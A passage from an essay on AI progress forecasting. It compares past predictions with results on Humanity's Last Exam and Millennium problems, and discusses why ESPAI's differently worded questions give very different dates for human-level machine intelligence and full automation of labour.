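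By contrast, most of the public predictions about 2025 collected by the LessWrong author jessicata turned out to overestimate AI, though jessicata cautioned that people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. One person predicted that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, but the best score jessicata found was 37.2 percent. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

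Another person gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, where 0 is perfect. ESPAI's panel, whose forecast reached 50 percent in 2050, presumably gave a small chance for 2025 and would have scored almost perfectly. The panel would have done far worse if both forecasts had been about any AI solving one by the end of 2026, so a forecaster's record can depend heavily on when someone checks it.

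### From tasks to HLMI

When progress is faster than almost everyone expected, any wording that produces earlier dates will tend to score better. This holds even if the wording misrepresents what respondents believed, provided the distortion happens to offset their caution. The same distortion would make the wording score worse on slow-moving tasks, such as those for robots. So even if the fixed-probabilities form scored better in the full comparison, that would not show that HLMI's 50 percent year should have been 2040, the date from that form, rather than 2057.

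HLMI also depends on the hardest task, which forecasts for typical tasks do little to predict. AI could do 38 of the 39 tasks years earlier than forecast and still fall short of HLMI because it couldn't do the last one, such as wiring a house. The mathematics results make the early dates look more plausible because they removed the items the panel considered hardest, but whichever task now comes last could still take decades.

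The time spans differ too. Most of the task forecasts that anyone can check look ten years ahead or less, while the two forms disagree most about HLMI at 20 to 40 years. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The result doesn't apply directly to HLMI forecasts, because those views concern risks rather than dates, but it gives no reason to assume that the best short-term forecasters, or the best short-term wording, will also be best for HLMI.

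Task outcomes are even less useful for explaining the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, because every item on the list is a task and so can't test the effect of asking about occupations. The closest available test is ESPAI's forecasts for four occupations. Once machines can do either the occupations or the tasks that make them up, an analyst could compare the forecast dates for the two.
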